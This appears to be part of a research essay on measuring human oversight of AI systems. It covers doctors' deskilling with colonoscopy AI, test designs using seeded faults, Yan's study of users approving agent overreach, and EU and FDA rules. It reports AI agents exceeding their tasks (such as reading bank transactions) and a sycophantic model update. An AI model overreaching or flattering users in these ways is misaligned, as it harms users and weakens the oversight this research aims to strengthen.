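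Asking users what has gone wrong won't reveal this either. Before participants read the scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked each of them to recall a failure they had experienced. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific one, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Nobody mentioned flattery. How often people recalled a kind of failure was unrelated to how many recognised it from experience after reading a scenario.

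### Loss of skill

If an AI does part of experts' work, they may also become worse at that part, as Mitchell and colleagues fear. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen, but the doctor has to find any it misses without help.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the software was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients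 before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The patients may have differed in other ways, since the researchers didn't know why more than a third of them had come. In a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Zhou also notes that the overall detection rate was 25.7%, below a US target of 35%, so the result may not apply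 to US doctors.

It isn't clear how much harm the fall did. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per patient hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after, though the margin of error allows for a rise or fall of about half. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that the fall was larger in centres with higher starting rates. Chance could explain some of that, because a centre that had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

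A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. "Experienced" doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial.

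| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI differed detectably from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 lies outside that range, although the two studies counted different growths. Less experienced doctors normally improve with practice, which could have masked a small loss in their results.

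Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the effect may be a habit that fades once doctors stop using AI. They cite research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking it. A change of habit also seems more plausible than doctors losing decades of skill in three months. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians, whom the AI didn't measurably help, may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues also mention work by Okumura's group, in which unaided detection held up over the three years after AI was introduced, though ordinary learning over that time could have masked a decline. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in this field, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

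For oversight, a temporary loss of skill may matter as much as a permanent one, because the doctors who have to catch the software's misses are still using it. The Polish study is closer to their situation, but it measured doctors with the software off. The relative fall in Poland was roughly a fifth. A similar fall in oversight would take a doctor who used to find 50% of the growths the software misses down to 40%. A hospital that tested its doctors just before introducing the software should therefore allow for a possible decline since then.

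Most patients can't read a scan, so they don't have that skill to lose. If experts lose theirs, the gap between experts and ordinary users narrows because the experts get worse. But people who let an AI write their letters or do their accounts do have a skill to lose, since they could once have checked the work themselves.

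## What a test would have to show before release

How often people catch a problem depends on who they are, what has gone wrong, where they are working and how long they have used the system, so "users review every action" is too vague to test. A developer could instead make a claim that a study could disprove, such as that adults who use an assistant for their own email and travel will, in their first three months, refuse at least 90% of its requests to do things they didn't ask for and at most 5% of its requests to do things they need done.

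The claim has to name the users because a result from one group may not hold for another. The 1,053 people who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's permission study were "paid developers", according to a chart caption that Willison quotes. Their result is direct evidence about developers but only indirect evidence about someone booking a holiday. The setting also matters. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what data an assistant could share, and found that the answers depended on the context and often allowed too much or too little. The catch rate in deployment is a weighted average over all groups, so even a well-supported claim about one group covers only the faults that group will meet.

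The developer should fix the claim and the pass mark before collecting data. Otherwise it could test several groups and report the one that did best.

### Running the study

The study needs two groups doing the same tasks: the expert testers a developer would normally use, and ordinary users of the kind named in the claim. Researchers would randomly assign half of each group to normal test conditions, with a quiet room and an instruction to look for faults. The other half would work under everyday conditions, with a job to finish and no such instruction. Suppose the catch rates came out like this:

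| | Test conditions | Everyday conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert testers | 80% | 35% |
| Ordinary users | 60% | 15% |

A developer who compared only experts under test conditions with users under everyday conditions would see a 65-point gap without knowing its cause. If the developer tested both experts and users under both conditions, it could see that the setting accounts for 45 points and the person for 20. Testing experts under everyday conditions would therefore remove most of the error.

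To measure these rates, researchers seed faults among normal outputs without telling participants what the study measures. A realistic base rate is hard to achieve because rare faults require large studies. If an agent makes one dangerous request in 1,000, seeding one in a session of 50 requests makes them 20 times as common as in real use, and people miss a smaller share of faults when faults are more common. Researchers could estimate this effect by showing randomly assigned groups one fault in every 10, 50 or 250 requests. They should also vary when the fault appears, because people may grow less careful during a session.

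A test needs to record separately whether people looked at a request, noticed a problem and acted on it. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues clicks through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. A log would show the same approval for that person as for someone who read the request and misjudged it. Researchers can record whether people opened the details and how long the request stayed on screen, though some people will stare at a request without reading it. To measure noticing, researchers can ask after the session whether anything seemed wrong, since asking earlier would reveal the test's purpose. They should also ask about some requests that had nothing wrong with them, because people may claim in hindsight to have noticed a problem.

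Recording each kind of oversight failure separately helps a developer choose a remedy. People who don't look may need fewer requests, people who look but don't notice may need clearer ones, and people who notice but approve anyway may need an easier way to refuse. Researchers also have to count refusals of sound requests to calculate the false alarm rate.

If the system passes, the developer can repeat the measurement in a limited release, with a small share of real users over several weeks. Unlike test participants, these users risk their own money and use what they know about their own lives. The developer should decide beforehand how low a catch rate would halt the release. Good ratings shouldn't override that decision, as they overrode testers' concerns when OpenAI launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

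### How many people the study needs

A test supports a claim if the result would be unlikely were the claim false. If users caught exactly 90% of faults, the probability of 29 catches in 29 independent trials would be

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$$

If users caught the fault 90% of the time, the chance of 29 catches in 29 trials would be just under 5% (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), so that result supports a rate above 90% with 95% confidence. Twenty-eight out of 28 would fall just short (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052). If one person misses the fault, the test needs 46 trials, and if two do, it needs 61.

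A test this small would fail many good systems. If users' true catch rate were 95%, all 29 would catch theirs only 23% of the time. With 200 trials and up to 12 misses allowed, the same system would pass about 80% of the time, while one with a catch rate of exactly 90% would pass about 3% of the time.

It takes far fewer people to show that oversight is bad. If users caught 90% of faults, the first three testers would all miss theirs only once in 1,000 tests. At the catch rate in Anthropic's study, this would happen about 65% of the time. The large sample made that estimate precise:

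$$\frac{143}{1053} \approx 13.6\%, \qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.136 \times 0.864}{1053}} \approx 0.021$$

A developer needs a margin of error this small, about two points, to compare two interfaces, but not to reject a claim of 90%.

These calculations assume independent trials. Twenty-nine catches by one alert person are evidence about that person. When each participant meets $m$ faults and results from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, researchers can estimate the effective number of trials by dividing the total by

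$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If 30 people each meet ten faults, the test produces 300 results. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, those 300 provide only as much information as about 107 independent results. The faults also have to vary, because testing 29 people on the same fault shows only how well people catch that fault.

### An experiment on permission rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a small study that used many parts of this design. Yan recruited US adults online, excluded people who worked in the software industry, and kept 113 of the 121 submissions after applying criteria registered in advance. All of the participants supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and other tasks. The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals, such as booking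 a ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with the trip budget.

One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, an AI model reviewed the actions beforehand, let eight run automatically and sent ten to the user. People in the third group first chose a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The assistant then followed their rules.

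| Group | People | Overreach blocked | Average requests per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| AI review first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between rules and AI review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added more participants after random assignment ended, but only to the rules group. These extra participants don't explain the gap between rules and approving every action, because it was 25.0 points among the 94 people from the randomised stage.

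The rules blocked so little because people seldom used them to decide in advance whether an action could run. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreach requests they were asked about. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically.

A test has to include the user's decision, as the group with AI review shows. The model sent all seven overreach actions to the user, so its catch rate was 100%, but users approved 46% of them. A developer who tested only the automated check would have missed those approvals and reported perfect protection.

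Yan also measured false alarms. People who had to approve each action blocked about 6% of the necessary ones. They could tell necessary actions from overreach fairly well, with a d′ of about 1.8, but still let through 40% of the overreach.

The results depended partly on what counted as a fault. Of the 34 people who reviewed each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. The task hadn't asked for a call, but many people might welcome one. Excluding the call raises the group's catch rate from 60% to 68%. Catch rates for individual actions ranged from 12% for the call to 79% for announcing publicly that the user was travelling. The browser game about agent commands had a similar problem. Its creator, scalex.dev, concedes that several commands were ambiguous because their risk depended on details of the computer that players couldn't see. Researchers can reduce such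 disputes by having several people, including some ordinary users, classify the faults before the study.

The study also shows how repeated decisions by the same person widen the margin of error. For the gap between rules and approving every action, the margin was 12 points. It would have been about nine if every decision had been independent.

The experiment would need several additions to support a release. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, far more than a useful assistant would attempt. The average session lasted about 11 minutes, and nobody's own money or messages were at risk. Yan recorded what people decided and how long they took, but not whether they had read the requests. The study also had no expert testers, so it can't show how well an expert test would have predicted the result. A survey of users would have been a poor substitute for the experiment, because people in all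 three groups reported a high sense of control.

### Using experts to predict users

A developer that can't test ordinary users before every release could test both groups once, in a bridging study, and calculate the ratio of their catch rates:

$$r = \frac{C_{\text{user}}}{C_{\text{expert}}}, \qquad \text{predicted } C_{\text{user}}^{\text{new}} = r \times C_{\text{expert}}^{\text{new}}$$

Suppose 120 of 200 experts and 48 of 200 users catch a seeded fault. Their rates are 60% and 24%, so the ratio of the users' rate to the experts' is 0.40. If 70 of 100 experts catch the faults in a later version, the predicted rate for users is 28%. The 95% interval, which allows for chance in all three samples, runs from about 21% to 38%. Testing 200 users directly would give a slightly narrower interval, so the main benefit of the bridging study is not having to recruit users again.

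That interval assumes that the ratio stays the same, which may not be true even if only the experts' catch rate changes. One could instead assume a constant difference in z, the scale that signal detection theory uses. For the later version, this predicts that users would catch 33% of the faults, close to the 28% predicted by a constant ratio. But if experts caught 95%, the prediction for users would be 38% with a constant ratio and 75% with a constant difference in z. The original study measured both groups at only one level of difficulty, so its results can't establish which assumption is right. A better bridging study would include easy and hard faults so that researchers could check which assumption fits both.

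New kinds of fault can also change the ratio. A ratio measured on wrong travel bookings, where users know their own plans best, would be a poor guide to the ratio for wrong drug doses.

A new interface can change the ratio of users' catch rate to experts' even when the faults stay the same. Yan's three groups came from the same population and supervised the same actions, but the catch rate was 59.6% when people approved every action and 39.6% when they wrote rules. If experts had caught 80% with both designs, the ratio would have been 0.75 for approving every action and 0.50 for writing rules. A developer who applied the first ratio to the rule-writing interface would have predicted that users would catch 60%, when they caught about 40%.

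A stronger model may raise or lower the ratio. In the earlier invented example about deception, the ratio was 0.50 for honest errors, 0.27 for errors that looked right and 0.84 for those that also passed the experts' quick checks. The ratio therefore needs to be measured again after a major change of model, even if the new model makes fewer errors.

The developer could give each new version to 50 users as a check. If the prediction is 28%, about 14 of them should catch the fault, though the number would usually vary between 8 and 20 by chance. A result outside that range would be a reason to repeat the full bridging study. But a check this small would usually miss a fall from 28% to 20%.

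### What regulators require

The European Union requires human oversight but not a test of this kind. Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, such as detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. It sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require developers to measure one with users. Its most concrete rule is that at least two competent people must separately verify a remote biometric identification match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

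The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use these systems to support the people they assign to oversight and to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams that have to document human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume it's enough. A chart can show who is responsible for catching faults, but not how many they catch.

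Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Both articles will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

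Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Meanwhile, companies have to work out for themselves what evidence to collect. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) find that the Act offers limited operational guidance, and they turn its requirements into questions for developers. The Commission's guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 could still recommend seeded errors and a minimum catch rate.

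The US Food and Drug Administration pays more attention to who takes part in a test. Its guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) is meant to make devices safe and effective for their intended users, uses and environments. A revision in August 2026 kept that focus, according to the consultancy Research Collective. Under this guidance, which isn't binding, a device that patients will use at home should be tested with patients, in conditions like those at home.

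On May 29, 2026, the FDA issued separate guidance on which of this evidence manufacturers should submit. That depends partly on how complex the interface is, whether it has a history of use and whether existing safeguards are adequate, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026). Manufacturers should keep the information even if they don't submit it. For AI, a history of use could be misleading if a familiar screen shows output from a new model with different faults.

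The FDA also published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. Design Science's *Impact of the New FDA Guidance* (2025) describes the guidance as significant for usability testing, and the consultancy Emergo by UL reads it as calling for tests of the person and the AI together. A company with a tool that predicts sepsis, for instance, should check that clinicians understand what triggered an alert. This comes close to a test of oversight, but clinicians might understand an alert and still believe it when it is wrong. To measure how often clinicians catch the tool's errors, the company would have to include false alerts and sepsis cases the tool missed. It would also need enough clinicians, because even a test in which 15 out of 15 people succeed supports only the claim that the success rate is above about 82%.

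The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a research programme called ARIA, short for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, that adds field testing to model testing and red-teaming. In field tests, people use an AI application under conditions closer to everyday use. Applying all three methods to the same application can show which problems appear only in ordinary use. If the red-teamers and field participants encountered the same seeded faults, NIST could also calculate a bridging ratio. But ARIA is a research programme, so developers don't have to pass its tests before a release.

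### Cost, speed, ethics and privacy

Developers worried about the cost of user studies can start with a small one, which is often enough to expose bad oversight, and pay for a larger one only if the first goes well. Yan recruited participants in two days and paid each of them $10, or about $1,200 in all, not counting platform fees and the researcher's time. Studies involving experts, long sessions or rare faults would cost far more.

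Simulated users would be cheaper still. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicted their participants' permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy. But a model with high average accuracy can still fail on rare requests, and the simulated patients in the Oxford trial did much better than the real participants.

Speed is a harder problem. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of coding agents as they stood on July 17. It added a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of its automated reviewer the week before, which could change the results. A study that takes three months could be out of date before it ends. A developer can save time by reusing results while the interface and the kinds of fault stay the same, and by testing a few users with each new model. But a two-day test can't measure habits that form over three months, so claims about long-term use would have to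 wait for a staged release.

Seeding faults may also seem unethical. Anthropic avoided causing harm by changing only the text of a request, so approving it never ran the dangerous command. This works for permission requests because the harm comes after the approval, but a reader may act on false medical advice at once. Researchers could use invented patients, but then participants couldn't notice a conflict with their own medical history. Researchers could instead correct the answer before a real patient acts on it, but they wouldn't learn whether the patient would have found the mistake later.

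Consent makes it harder to hide the purpose of a test. *Article 60* of the EU AI Act lets developers test high-risk systems in real-world conditions, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to more products. But under *Article 61*, participants must first be told the "nature and objectives" of the test. If researchers explain that they want to see who refuses dangerous requests, people will look for dangerous requests. Yan told participants only that the study concerned collaboration with an AI assistant, and a regulator might not accept such a general description. Researchers could randomly assign participants to receive more or less detail and measure how much the explanation raises the catch rate.

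An independent ethics board could judge whether a vague description is acceptable. Yan's study had no such review because the researcher had no access to a board. The lack of review matters less for a simulation that touches no real accounts than for a company that seeds faults in its customers' work.

Users may not want a developer to watch how they work. When Anthropic compared harmful actions in real sessions, it used only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. This respects users' choices, but people who opt in may be more trusting than those who don't, and so may catch fewer faults. Seeded faults can reduce how much a developer needs to see. Someone has to examine a user's emails or files to find a natural fault that the user missed, but with a seeded fault the developer already knows what was wrong and needs to record only whether the user opened the details, how long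 they took and whether they refused.
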